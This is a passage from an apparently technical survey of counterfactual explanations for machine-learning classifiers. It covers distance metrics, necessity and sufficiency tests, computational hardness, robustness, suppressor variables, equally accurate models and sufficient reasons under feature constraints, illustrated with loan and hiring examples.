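Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which solves the problem of units. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) points out that multiplying a feature by a constant then leaves the solution unchanged, because the deviation is multiplied by the same constant. But the choice of spread measure can still affect which change is smallest. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, divides each numerical feature by its range instead. In the small model both ranges are 1, so lowering $x_1$ remains the smaller change. If the median absolute deviation is 0.05 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, dividing by it makes the two changes about 2.2 and 2, so changing $x_2$ becomes the smaller one. The median absolute deviation also can't be used as a divisor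 when more than half of the people share a value, such as a debt of zero, because it is then zero.

For the $28,000 loan, the set with the fewest features may also not be the one that requires the smallest change. Changing the loan amount alone flips the decision, but the amount has to fall by $16,122. Raising income by $9,065 and the lower credit score by 16 points also flips it. If a dollar of income counts the same as a dollar of loan, this second change is smaller in $L_1$ distance whenever a credit-score point counts for less than about $441. How much a point should count for can't be determined from the classifier.

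A sensible check is to repeat the search with another distance and see whether it selects the same features. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests the counterfactual explanations that language models write for their own decisions. For one model, it repeats its measurements with other distances, including one based on how similar two descriptions of a person are in meaning.

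### Testing whether a feature is necessary or sufficient

Flip sets describe one decision at a time. To summarise a feature's role over many decisions, Mothilal and colleagues run a counterfactual search under restrictions and count how often it succeeds:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{found by changing only this feature}}{\text{requested}}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{found by changing any features}}{\text{requested}} - \frac{\text{found with this feature fixed}}{\text{requested}}$$

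Suppose a developer requests 100 counterfactuals. The search finds all 100 if every feature may change, 90 if income must stay fixed, and 30 if only income may change. Income then has a necessity of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.1.

The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" can be misleading here. A necessity of 1 means that changing the feature alone can flip every decision, even if changing other features can do so too. A sufficiency of 1 means that no decision can be flipped while the feature stays fixed, so the feature belongs to every flip set. Its value is then a sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. For the refused applicant, changing either income or debt can flip the decision, so both features have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. If neither may change by more than £5,000, she needs both changes, so both features have a necessity of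 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

In 2020 Mothilal's group applied the tests to the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. The group used 200 test inputs from each of three data sets on income and credit. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The other 17 features together had a necessity of almost 100%. Sufficiency was near zero for the top features in two of the data sets. In the third, from LendingClub, it stayed below 20% in the main tests even for the loan grade, which dominated both rankings.

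Comparing one feature with 17 others is uneven, and the necessity score is also biased against features with few possible values. Changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one counterfactual per input, so if the test requires eight different ones, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 1/8. Still, changing all three top features together failed to flip some decisions, which supports the warning against relying on importance rankings.

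The group also ranked features by how often they changed in counterfactuals. In the German credit data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the top two for 98% of inputs. That ranking used DiCE, a program that searches for several counterfactuals that differ from one another, which accounts for some of the disagreement. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't require counterfactuals to differ, agreement with LIME and SHAP was better but only moderate.

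*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applied the tests to language models, comparing the order of the three features that a model cites for its decision with their measured necessity and sufficiency. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.014, almost no relation, to 0.755. No model was consistently best. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for instance, had a correlation with sufficiency of 0.698 when it monitored prompts but only 0.273 when it recommended advisors. Three features can be ordered in only six ways, so the correlation for a single answer is crude, and only the averages are very informative.

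*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the tests to the assessment of possible oil and gas sites. It proposes that the most important feature should ideally be both the most necessary and the most sufficient. The example of the refused applicant shows why this isn't always possible. When changing either of two features can flip a decision, neither is sufficient, so a ranking isn't wrong just because its top feature is not sufficient.

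### When finding the smallest set is too hard

For some classifiers, no known method always finds the smallest change quickly. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results. The problem is easy for a single decision tree or a linear classifier, but NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for models that combine many trees. A method that always solved these NP-hard cases quickly could also solve a large family of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

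Artelt's group prove that finding a change that is nearly the smallest is, in the worst case, no easier than finding the smallest. For ReLU networks, combined trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers with yes-or-no features, no fast method can guarantee a change within even an exponentially large factor of the smallest, unless all those other problems have fast methods too. The proofs encode a hard logic puzzle in the classifier, so that a method with even a very loose guarantee would also solve the puzzle.

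Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) similarly conclude in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for a single prediction by a neural network or a combination of trees, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. This holds even if all the replacement values come from one reference record, as in the search of Fernández-Loría and colleagues. If the goal is instead to change decisions on average over a whole data set, and the features are independent, adding the most effective feature at each step gives a set whose size is within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of records of the smallest possible.

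A set that is minimal by inclusion is easier to find if features may take any value. Adding a feature to a set that can flip the decision never stops it from doing so, because the new feature can keep its original value. A program can therefore start with all features and go through them one by one, discarding each feature if the remaining ones can still flip the decision. This shortcut fails with fixed replacement values, because an added change can undo a flip, as in Bertossi's table. It also fails if a set must flip the decision with some minimum probability when its features vary at random. For a neural network, the shortcut can be slow, because the program must determine at each step whether any combination of values would flip the decision.

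These results concern the worst case as the number of features grows, and they mostly don't cover continuous features. A lender with twelve features can still test all 4,095 sets. The choice of distance can also matter. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with continuous features, the closest counterfactual is easy to find with straight-line distance but hard to find with $L_1$. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonably good explanation in many applications, and choosing a different type of classifier when the best explanation is required. A lender that uses a neural network and a heuristic search should describe its result as the smallest set the search found.

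### When features move unexpectedly

A small flip set is attractive because it requires few changes, but it relies on many other features staying the same. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) examines what happens when adverse perturbations affect either the features to be changed or those meant to stay the same.

Suppose the refused applicant with £10,000 in debt aims for an income of £40,000, which would just get her the loan. If her raise takes her only to £39,000, she is refused, but another £1,000 would get her the loan. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that any such setback to a changed feature invalidates the closest counterfactual, because that counterfactual lies on the decision boundary. The person can always recover by going further in the same direction. Allowing for the setback in advance, for example by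 aiming for £42,000, avoids the problem and adds almost no computation.

A disturbance to an unchanged feature can be worse. If her debt grows by £2,000, she can pay it off or compensate with more income. But if the classifier also uses inflation and inflation rises, she can't lower it and may be unable to get the loan. Such disturbances are also harder to guard against, because a moderate one can flip the decision back even where the largest does not. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore test a random sample of them, which is slower and doesn't guarantee that the decision will hold.

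In the 2022 experiments, the researchers used random forests and neural networks on five data sets and chose plausible disturbances for each feature. An ordinary search seldom happened to find a robust explanation. For random forests, the share of its explanations that matched those from a search for robustness to both kinds of disturbance ranged from none in the income data to 54% in the house-price data. After random disturbances, the total effort needed to reach the original target was typically 5 to 10 times what the explanation had indicated, and over 100 times in some cases with the income data. Without disturbances, robust explanations required 1 to 7 times as much effort as ordinary ones. Allowing for setbacks to the changed features worked well on all five data sets, but the sampling method for unchanged features helped little on the credit data.

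Those experiments kept the classifier fixed. More recently, researchers have also studied whether an explanation remains valid after the lender retrains its model, and Artelt and colleagues list finding the closest explanation that does as NP-hard for ReLU networks. Virgolin and Fracaros also assumed that features are independent. If a disturbance to one feature affects others, as when losing a job lowers income and raises debt, a person may face setbacks both in the feature she is changing and in one she expected to stay the same.

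## Check for features that enter only through correlation

Suppose that many applicants report £5,000 more income in December because of a yearly bonus. A lender's classifier learns to subtract the bonus and approves everyone who meets this condition:

$$\text{reported income} - £5{,}000 \times (\text{applied in December}) \geq £40{,}000$$

A lender refuses an applicant with a regular income of £37,000 who applies in December and reports £42,000. The month alone is a flip set, because the lender would count the whole £42,000 if the form were dated June. But if she had really applied in June, she would have reported £37,000, and the lender would still have refused her.

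The month is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the outcome on its own that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. December applicants are as likely to repay loans as other applicants, but the month makes the income figure more informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need the patient's age to predict the disease from a blood pressure reading.

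### How a suppressor gets into the nearest counterfactual

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a model with only two features. The class $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The second feature contains no information about the class, but it does contain information about the noise in the first. Given $x_2$, the best estimate of $\eta_1$ is $kx_2$, where

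$$k = c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Subtracting this estimate from $x_1$ leaves the class plus a smaller amount of noise:

$$x_1 - kx_2 = z + (\eta_1 - k\eta_2)$$

The best classifier predicts $+1$ when this score is positive, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -k)$. If $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, then $k$ is about 1.01, and the subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ does no better than chance, but adding $x_2$ to a classifier that uses only $x_1$ raises its accuracy from 87% to 97%.

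Now consider the input $(1, 0)$, which the classifier assigns to class $+1$. The decision boundary is the line $x_1 = kx_2$, and every point on it has the form $(kt, t)$. For an input $(\xi_1, \xi_2)$, the squared straight-line distance to such a point is $(kt - \xi_1)^2 + (t - \xi_2)^2$, which is smallest at

$$t = \frac{k\xi_1 + \xi_2}{k^2 + 1}.$$

This is the perpendicular projection of the input onto the line. For $(1, 0)$ it gives $t \approx 0.50$, so the nearest counterfactual is about $(0.51, 0.50)$. Half of the change falls on a feature that has nothing to do with the class. In general, $x_2$ moves by $k$ times as much as $x_1$ in the opposite direction, so it moves whenever $c$ is not zero. (The closed formula that Wilming and colleagues print for this point does not satisfy $x_1 = kx_2$, so anyone who repeats the calculation should use the projection.)

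Changing both features is unnecessary. Lowering $x_1$ to 0 reaches the boundary, and so does raising $x_2$ to about 0.99. The distance determines which of these changes the search returns:

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | (0.51, 0.50) | both |
| $L_1$, unscaled | (1, 0.99) | only the suppressor |
| $L_1$, scaled by median absolute deviation | (0, 0) | only $x_1$ |

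Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which helps here because $x_2$ varies less than $x_1$. The deviations are about 0.48 for $x_2$ and 1.03 for $x_1$, so the change to $x_2$ counts as 2.1 and the change to $x_1$ as 0.97. In this two-feature model, minimizing the scaled distance never changes the suppressor, $x_2$.

It gives no such protection when one suppressor corrects several features. Suppose three readings each equal the class plus $x_2$ plus a little noise of their own, with the same overall spread as $x_1$. The best classifier averages the readings and subtracts $x_2$. To lower the score by 1, a single reading has to move by 3, which counts as 2.9 after scaling. Moving $x_2$ by 1 counts as only 2.1, so the search changes only $x_2$, the suppressor.

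### Is it a mistake to credit the suppressor?

Wilming and colleagues warn that readers of such an explanation may wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is correlated with the classifier's decision, or even causally influences it. They are right about the correlation. The covariance between $x_2$ and the score is $cs_1s_2 - ks_2^2$, which is zero, and because the noise is normally distributed, the decision is independent of $x_2$.

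But $x_2$ does influence the decision, since a classifier's inputs cause its output. If $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, the prediction changes. The actual class does not depend on $x_2$, though, so it would be a mistake to infer that changing $x_2$ in the world would change the class.

This is the reverse of the example from Janzing and colleagues, in which a feature that the model did not use predicted its decisions perfectly. Here the model's decisions depend on a feature that does not predict them on its own. An auditor who looked only for correlations between single features and decisions in the lender's records would miss it.

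Haufe and colleagues think such cases raise doubt about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their simplest example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $X_2$ is independent of it. The model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. A real-world change to $X_2$ alters $X_1$ by the opposite amount, so the model's output stays the same. The December applicant is in the same position, because applying in another month would also change the income she reports. Their doubt is reasonable for real-world changes, but for input changes the model clearly uses $X_2$. Its output depends on the value entered for $X_2$, so a clerk who mistypes that value will get a different result.

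The distinction matters when the suppressor is a protected characteristic. Suppose a hiring test scores women 5 points too low, and the employer's classifier adds 5 points to women's scores before comparing them with a pass mark of 60. It accepts a woman who scored 57, and it would also accept a man of equal ability, who would have scored 62. Changing only her sex to male on the form flips the decision and wrongly suggests favouritism, because her score stays at 57. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model's weight on a protected attribute may serve to remove that attribute's influence from the output.

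Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for methods that rate the importance of features, the statistical association property: every feature that the method marks as important must be associated with the outcome. They argue that debugging, scientific discovery and the search for ways to intervene all require this property. Counterfactual explanations lack it, as do LIME and the usual forms of SHAP.

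This requirement is too strict for some of those purposes. A developer checking the effect of data-entry errors needs to know that a wrong month can flip a decision. Requiring an association when searching for useful interventions would exclude the payment reminders discussed earlier, which help people repay but show no overall association with repayment. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the property is not sufficient either. The savings account that merely signals a steady job meets it without affecting repayment. However, the requirement does keep readers from assuming that every feature in an explanation is associated with the outcome.

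Real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome, as Wilming and colleagues concede. Suppose $x_2$ contains a little of the class, so that $x_2 = \varepsilon z + \eta_2$. The best weights are then proportional to

$$\bigl(s_2^2 - \varepsilon c s_1 s_2,\;\; \varepsilon s_1^2 - c s_1 s_2\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the same noise as before, the weights are about $(0.35, -0.27)$. Members of class $+1$ now have a higher $x_2$ on average, but a higher $x_2$ lowers the classifier's score for that class. A counterfactual explanation may therefore involve lowering $x_2$ to reach class $+1$. When $\varepsilon$ is about 0.63, the two effects cancel and the weight on $x_2$ is zero. No explanation then includes $x_2$, although it is clearly associated with the class.

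### Near-duplicates share the weight

Correlation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Return to the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, and whose lender requires income to exceed debt by £30,000. Suppose the form now records income twice, once as an annual salary and once as monthly pay, which the lender multiplies by twelve. The classifier gives half the weight to each figure:

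$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{annual} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(12 \times \text{monthly}) - \text{debt} \geq £30{,}000$$

This rule gives the same decisions as before whenever the two figures on the form agree. But changing the decision through the annual salary alone now takes a raise of £20,000 instead of £10,000. It also produces an odd input, in which somebody earns £50,000 a year but receives £2,500 a month. If the form recorded income five times with equal weights, one figure alone would need to rise by £50,000.

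Recording income twice also makes debt more prominent in the explanation. With a single income figure, raising income and paying off debt tied under the $L_1$ distance. With two, any change made through income alone totals £20,000, while clearing the debt still takes £10,000, so the search always chooses the debt. Under straight-line distance, the explanation used to split the gap evenly between income and debt. Now each income figure rises by about £3,300 and debt falls by about £6,700.

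An equal split is not the only possible one. If the two figures agree throughout the training data, the data determine only the sum of their weights. These three classifiers make the same decision on every consistent form:

| Weights (annual, monthly × 12) | Change to annual figure alone | Change to monthly × 12 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | up £20,000 | up £20,000 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | up £11,100 | up £100,000 |
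| 1.5, −0.5 | up £6,700 | *down* £20,000 |

The last classifier would have approved the applicant's loan if her monthly pay had been lower. Training methods that penalise large weights favour splitting the weight evenly between features, but when the features are merely similar, noise in the data can still produce a negative weight.

Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020). The credit data recorded separately how often a person had paid 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and at least 90 days late. One applicant had three delays of the shortest kind, none of the middle kind and four of the longest. A search based on a linear classifier recommended changing these counts to two, two and four, which would mean paying 60 to 89 days late twice.

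### Equally accurate models can give different explanations

The three classifiers in the table are an extreme case of a common situation, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the set of near-optimal models a Rashomon set. A feature that enters an explanation only because of how one model happened to divide the weight may drop out of the explanation when the lender retrains the model.

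Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, turn this into a test for a single counterfactual. For a linear score, they approximate the set of near-optimal weights by an ellipsoid around the trained weights $\hat\theta$. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input $x$ is

$$\hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x^\top H^{-1} x}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the extra training loss a model may have and still count as near-optimal. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss grows as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. If the lowest score reaches the approval threshold, the counterfactual works for every model in the ellipsoid.

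The formula explains why changing only one near-duplicate is fragile. Moving weight from one duplicate to the other hardly affects the loss, so the near-optimal models include many different splits. They agree about inputs in which the two features match but disagree widely about the others. Take two features in standard units with equal weights and correlation $r$, and suppose that $H$ is proportional to their correlation matrix. Starting from average values, raising one feature by 2 gives the same score as raising both by 1. But the amount subtracted under the square root is larger for the single change, by a factor of

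$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 - r}}.$$

The factor is 1.4 for uncorrelated features and 10 for features with a correlation of 0.98. Turbal and colleagues' guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, so a lender loses it by switching to a different type of model. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues let only the last layer vary.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested such switches in 2020 on two credit data sets, with 10 and 23 features. They generated counterfactuals for one linear model or random forest, then checked whether these also worked for other models with similar error rates. One of their three search methods used a neural network to keep its suggestions close to real applicants. Its counterfactuals worked for other models more often than those from the two methods that looked for the smallest change, but on one data set they did slightly worse when the switch was from a forest to linear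 models. They also required larger changes.

A counterfactual found for one model can fail on another even when both are the same type. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) trained random forests twice on the same data, so that the two forests differed only through the randomness of training. They found the nearest counterfactuals for the original forest and tried them on the new one. The share that still worked was 92% on data about criminal reoffending, 35% on German credit data and 17% on data about spam emails.

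A counterfactual that lies exactly on the boundary has the votes of only half the trees, so one would expect it to fail about half the time. Many failed more often, probably because a search for the smallest change tends to find places where the forest has crossed the threshold by chance. Requiring a larger majority of trees made the explanations much more robust while making the changes only slightly larger.

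Forel and colleagues also tried to make counterfactuals resemble real data. Their counterfactuals ended up much further from the original input but were hardly more robust. The 2020 result may have been more favourable because the two groups used different methods for this. Resemblance to real data is therefore not enough to show that an explanation will remain valid after the classifier is retrained.

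More recent work has found similar disagreement in importance scores. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ranked features in ten models with similar accuracy and found that a considerable share of the features differed widely in rank. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) compared several accurate models of credit data with known correct Shapley values. SHAP values differed between models, and sometimes so did the order of importance.

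### Tests with features known to be irrelevant

Real data rarely come with a list of the features that ought to appear in an explanation. Researchers can get around this by adding features they know to be irrelevant. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) simulated a shop that decides how much of each of 20 products to order. Demand depended on two features, and two added features were pure noise. A random forest with 100 trees used all four to choose the order.

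For each order, they took an alternative and asked how the features would have had to differ to justify it. When the alternative only had to cost less than the original order, the explanations mostly changed the relevant features. When it had to be the best of all possible orders, the explanations changed all four features about equally. Increasing the sample from 50 to 800 observations did not change this pattern.

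The likely reason is that the researchers computed each alternative from a randomly drawn situation, in which the noise features also had different values. To make exactly that order optimal again, the search had to reproduce most of the situation, including the parts that mattered only because the forest had fitted some noise. A classifier with two classes has only one alternative to the current decision, so if that alternative is better than the current decision, it is also the best. The more favourable result is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary counterfactual explanations. It also agrees with the same group's 2022 experiments, in which counterfactuals mostly left features with little predictive importance unchanged.

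However, neither result provides much evidence about suppressors, because the two noise features were independent of everything else. A suppressor is correlated with an informative feature and improves predictions, so a search that concentrates on predictive features will tend to include it.

Tests with known suppressors exist mainly for methods that score feature importance. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing these methods, includes artificial images whose class depends on whether they contain a T-shaped or an L-shaped pattern. Smoothing the background noise makes pixels outside the pattern correlate with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. Explanation methods often highlighted these suppressors, and their scores for finding the true pattern fell. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also describes the problem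 as affecting common explanation methods, not just attempts to interpret the weights of linear models.

For counterfactual explanations, the evidence is still mostly mathematical. One obstacle to empirical testing is that researchers don't agree on how to score these explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines for choosing measures beyond checking that the decision changes. A counterfactual can pass that check even if it changes only a suppressor.

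### How to check a feature

To help sort the features in an explanation, the developer can measure each feature's association with the outcome, ignoring all other features, and how much accuracy the classifier loses when retrained without that feature.

| | Accuracy falls without it | Accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Associated with the outcome** | It carries information of its own | Other features carry the same information |
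| **Not associated with the outcome** | It may be a suppressor | It is probably noise |

In the model from Wilming and colleagues, $x_2$ has no association with the class, but removing it lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. It therefore belongs at the bottom left. Monthly pay belongs at the top right if the form also asks for the annual salary. Developers should remove near-duplicates one at a time and then together, because when only one is removed, the others still carry the same information and make it look dispensable.

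If the classifier's training involves randomness, it also helps to retrain the classifier several times on the same data and repeat the search each time. For a linear model, one can retrain on random samples of the records instead. A feature that appears in only some of the resulting explanations may be there because of chance variation in training.

Payment reminders can end up at the bottom left of the table, like the month of application, even though reminders do affect whether people repay. To tell such features apart, the developer also has to know how the data came about, for example that the lender sends reminders to customers it considers risky, or that employers pay bonuses in December.

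## Remove explanations made redundant by dependent features

Some features depend on each other exactly. Anyone with a mortgage owns a home, and a form with fields for both annual and monthly pay records the same income twice. One decision can then have many explanations that describe the same fact. The methods for removing these repeats start from sufficient reasons, which explain why a classifier made its decision, rather than from flip sets, which explain why it didn't make a different one.

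### How sufficient reasons relate to flip sets

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. More exactly, for an input $x$ with decision $C(x)$, the values of the features in $S$ are a sufficient reason if

$$C(x') = C(x)\ \text{ for every input } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S,$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ has this property.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses a classifier that answers "yes" if $f_1 = 1$ or $f_2 = 1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, either value guarantees a "yes", so each feature is a sufficient reason on its own. Both features have to change to get a "no", so the only flip set is the pair. For the input $(0, 0)$, the only sufficient reason contains both features, and each feature is a flip set on its own. The same is true of the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000.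 Changing either figure can get her the loan, so only the two together guarantee the refusal.

Each flip set contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason. If it contained none of a reason's features, all the values in that reason would stay the same, and the decision could not change. Likewise, if we fix at least one feature from every flip set, no flip set can change as a whole, so the decision is certain. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flip set, and vice versa. A complete list of either is therefore enough to work out the other. Here features may take any value in their range. If each feature can only move to a fixed replacement value, this relationship still holds, but a sufficient reason guarantees the decision only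 against those replacements.

The duality can expose a missing explanation, as it does in the paper's example. A decision tree predicts whether somebody will read a text. The person skips long texts, reads short ones that open a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author that opens a new thread, the paper gives "short and new" as the only sufficient reason. But there are two flip sets: the length alone, and the thread and author together. The minimal sets that share a feature with both are length with thread and length with author, so "short and by a known author" must also be a sufficient reason. Indeed, the person reads such texts whether or not the thread is new.

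Sufficient reasons tend to be much longer than flip sets. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, computed both for 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. For models that combine many trees, sufficient reasons averaged 9 features and flip sets averaged 2. For neural networks, the averages were about 20 and 2. They also combine the two into one statement, which lists the features to change and those to keep fixed to guarantee the new decision. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or when $x_3$ is 1. For the input $(1, 0, 0)$, the statement could be "change $x_2$ and keep $x_1$, whatever happens to $x_3$". For the tree models, the list of features to keep averaged about 8. Dependence between features can make some entries in such long lists unnecessary.

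### How dependence multiplies sufficient reasons

A constraint is a rule about which combinations of feature values can occur, and a possible input is one that breaks no constraint. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require a sufficient reason to guarantee the decision only for possible inputs. This shortens reasons such as "pregnant and a woman", which becomes "pregnant" if only women can be pregnant. But Cooper and Amgoud show that the definition also admits unnecessary reasons.

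A sufficient reason can be superfluous when features depend on each other. In the paper's example, the classifier answers "yes" exactly when $f_1 = 0$, and the combination $f_1 = 1$, $f_2 = 0$ never occurs. Suppose $f_1$ is having a mortgage, $f_2$ is owning a home, and the lender approves an applicant who has neither. "No mortgage" is a sufficient reason for the approval. "No home" is also sufficient, because people without a home have no mortgage, but it is superfluous because the classifier ignores home ownership.

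A reason can also be redundant. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. This is the "$f_1$ or $f_2$" classifier again, except that one combination of features, pregnant but not a woman, is now impossible. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both sufficient reasons, but "pregnant" is redundant because "woman" already covers everyone it applies to.

The number of unneeded reasons can be enormous. Suppose ten features record whether an applicant paid each of the last ten bills on time. An eleventh feature marks reliable payers, and it is on exactly when at least five payments were on time. The classifier reads only this mark. For an applicant who paid every bill on time, the mark is a sufficient reason, but so is any set of five punctual payments, because five are enough to turn the mark on. That makes

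$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

five-feature reasons beside the single feature that the classifier reads. (Cooper and Amgoud describe the general case with $n$ features and print the count as $\binom{n}{k}$, where $k$ is $n/2$ rounded down. For $n = 11$ that would be 462, but the sets come from the other $n - 1$ features, so the count should be $\binom{n-1}{k}$.)

### What the constraints do to counterfactuals

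Restricting a search to possible inputs can add a feature to the explanation that the classifier ignores, as it did with the duplicate salary features earlier. In the mortgage example, changing $f_1$ alone would describe somebody with a mortgage and no home, so the explanation has to be "with a mortgage and a home of your own, you would have been refused". This follows from the duality, since a flip set has to share a feature with both "no mortgage" and "no home".

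The punctual applicant's case is worse. Any possible input without the mark has at most four payments on time, so at least six payments have to change along with the mark. Those six can be chosen in 210 ways, each giving a flip set of seven features, whereas an input change needs only the mark.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that this happens generally. The duality still holds when constraints rule out some inputs. Every original sufficient reason contains a new one that may be shorter, while every new flip set contains an original one and may be longer. In their 2022 experiments with boosted trees on census data about income, the smallest sufficient reason fell from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average, and the smallest flip set grew from 1.1 to 2.1. On other data, the smallest flip set sometimes grew from 1 feature to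 15. The 2026 averages of about 2 features per flip set come from searches that allowed every combination of values, so constraints could have made the smallest flip sets larger but not smaller.

A constraint can even eliminate a flip set. Suppose a classifier outputs whether the number of 1s among three features is odd, and the first two features are always equal. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, changing the first feature alone flips the output but is impossible, and changing the first two together leaves the number odd, so the third feature is the only flip set left. The December loan applicant was in a similar position, because changing the month flipped the decision only if her reported income stayed the same. Yu and colleagues found no such case in their experiments.

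### Keep the reasons that cover the most

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy compares how widely the reasons apply. The coverage of a reason $E$ is the set of possible inputs that have the values in $E$:

$$\mathrm{cov}(E) = \{x \text{ possible} : x \text{ agrees with } E\}.$$

The procedure then has four steps.

1. Write down the constraints and discard all impossible inputs.
2. Find the sets of values that guarantee the decision for the remaining inputs.
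3. Remove a set if its coverage lies strictly inside the coverage of another.
4. Where several sets have the same coverage, remove unnecessary features and keep one set.

Applied to the three examples, this leaves one reason in each:

| Decision to explain | Reason kept | Inputs covered | Reasons removed | Inputs covered by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of someone with no mortgage and no home | no mortgage | 2 | no home | 1 |
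| "Yes" for a pregnant woman | woman | 2 | pregnant | 1 |
| Approval of someone with ten punctual payments | the mark | 638 | 252 sets of five payments | 32 |

The last row counts payment records. Of the 1,024 possible records, 638 have at least five punctual payments. A particular set of five punctual payments leaves the other five free to vary, so it covers only $2^5 = 32$ of those 638 records.

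Step 4 deals with reasons that are exactly equivalent. Suppose a bank labels customers "prime" exactly when they have a high income and no arrears. Then the reasons "prime", "high income and no arrears", and "prime, high income and no arrears" all cover the same people. The step removes the last reason and keeps either of the others.

Gorji and Rubin considered requiring the widest coverage but decided against it, because it can remove a shorter reason. In their study of head-injury patients, a decision tree predicts a good outcome for one patient. One sufficient reason is that the patient is in the first of seven age bands and has two particular clinical findings. The other is that the patient is in neither of the last two age bands and has the same findings. The second reason needs four values instead of three, but it covers patients in five age bands. They report both, since logic alone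 cannot determine whether a reader would prefer a short reason or a general one. A reader who wants to know how the classifier treats people in general should prefer the second, which also avoids the false impression that only patients in the first band do well.

The remedy filters reasons but doesn't change which inputs are possible. Anyone with a mortgage owns a home, so a counterfactual restricted to possible inputs still has to change both features. But the filter shows which change matters. If "no mortgage" is the only reason left, the duality gives a flip set containing only the mortgage.

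This is useful in checks for discrimination. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a rule under which only men get a bonus, in a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. A woman who has taken this leave gets no bonus. To show that her sex was the reason, one would look for an employee who differs from her only in sex, but no man can have taken that leave. A search restricted to possible inputs therefore finds no evidence. The coverage criterion does find evidence, because it removes "took leave", which covers fewer refused employees than "woman", and leaves "woman" as the only reason.

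An auditor could also enter the impossible man on the form and see the decision flip. That works here, but impossible inputs can also mislead. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, the form has separate boxes for "male" and "female", and the classifier gives a bonus to anyone who has met their goals and ticked either box. If a man has met his goals, clearing the "male" box on his form removes his bonus, which suggests bias. Yet every real employee ticks one of the boxes, so the bonus depends only on the goals. Adding the constraint that exactly one box is ticked leaves "met their goals" as the only remaining reason.

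### The cost, and what a sample gives up

Checking whether some values guarantee a decision takes one search for a counterexample, which is a possible input that has those values but gets a different decision. The coverage test nests this search inside another, because it has to look for a counterexample to every candidate reason with wider coverage. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the test is complete for the complexity class $\Pi_2^P$, so it is as hard as any problem with this nested form.

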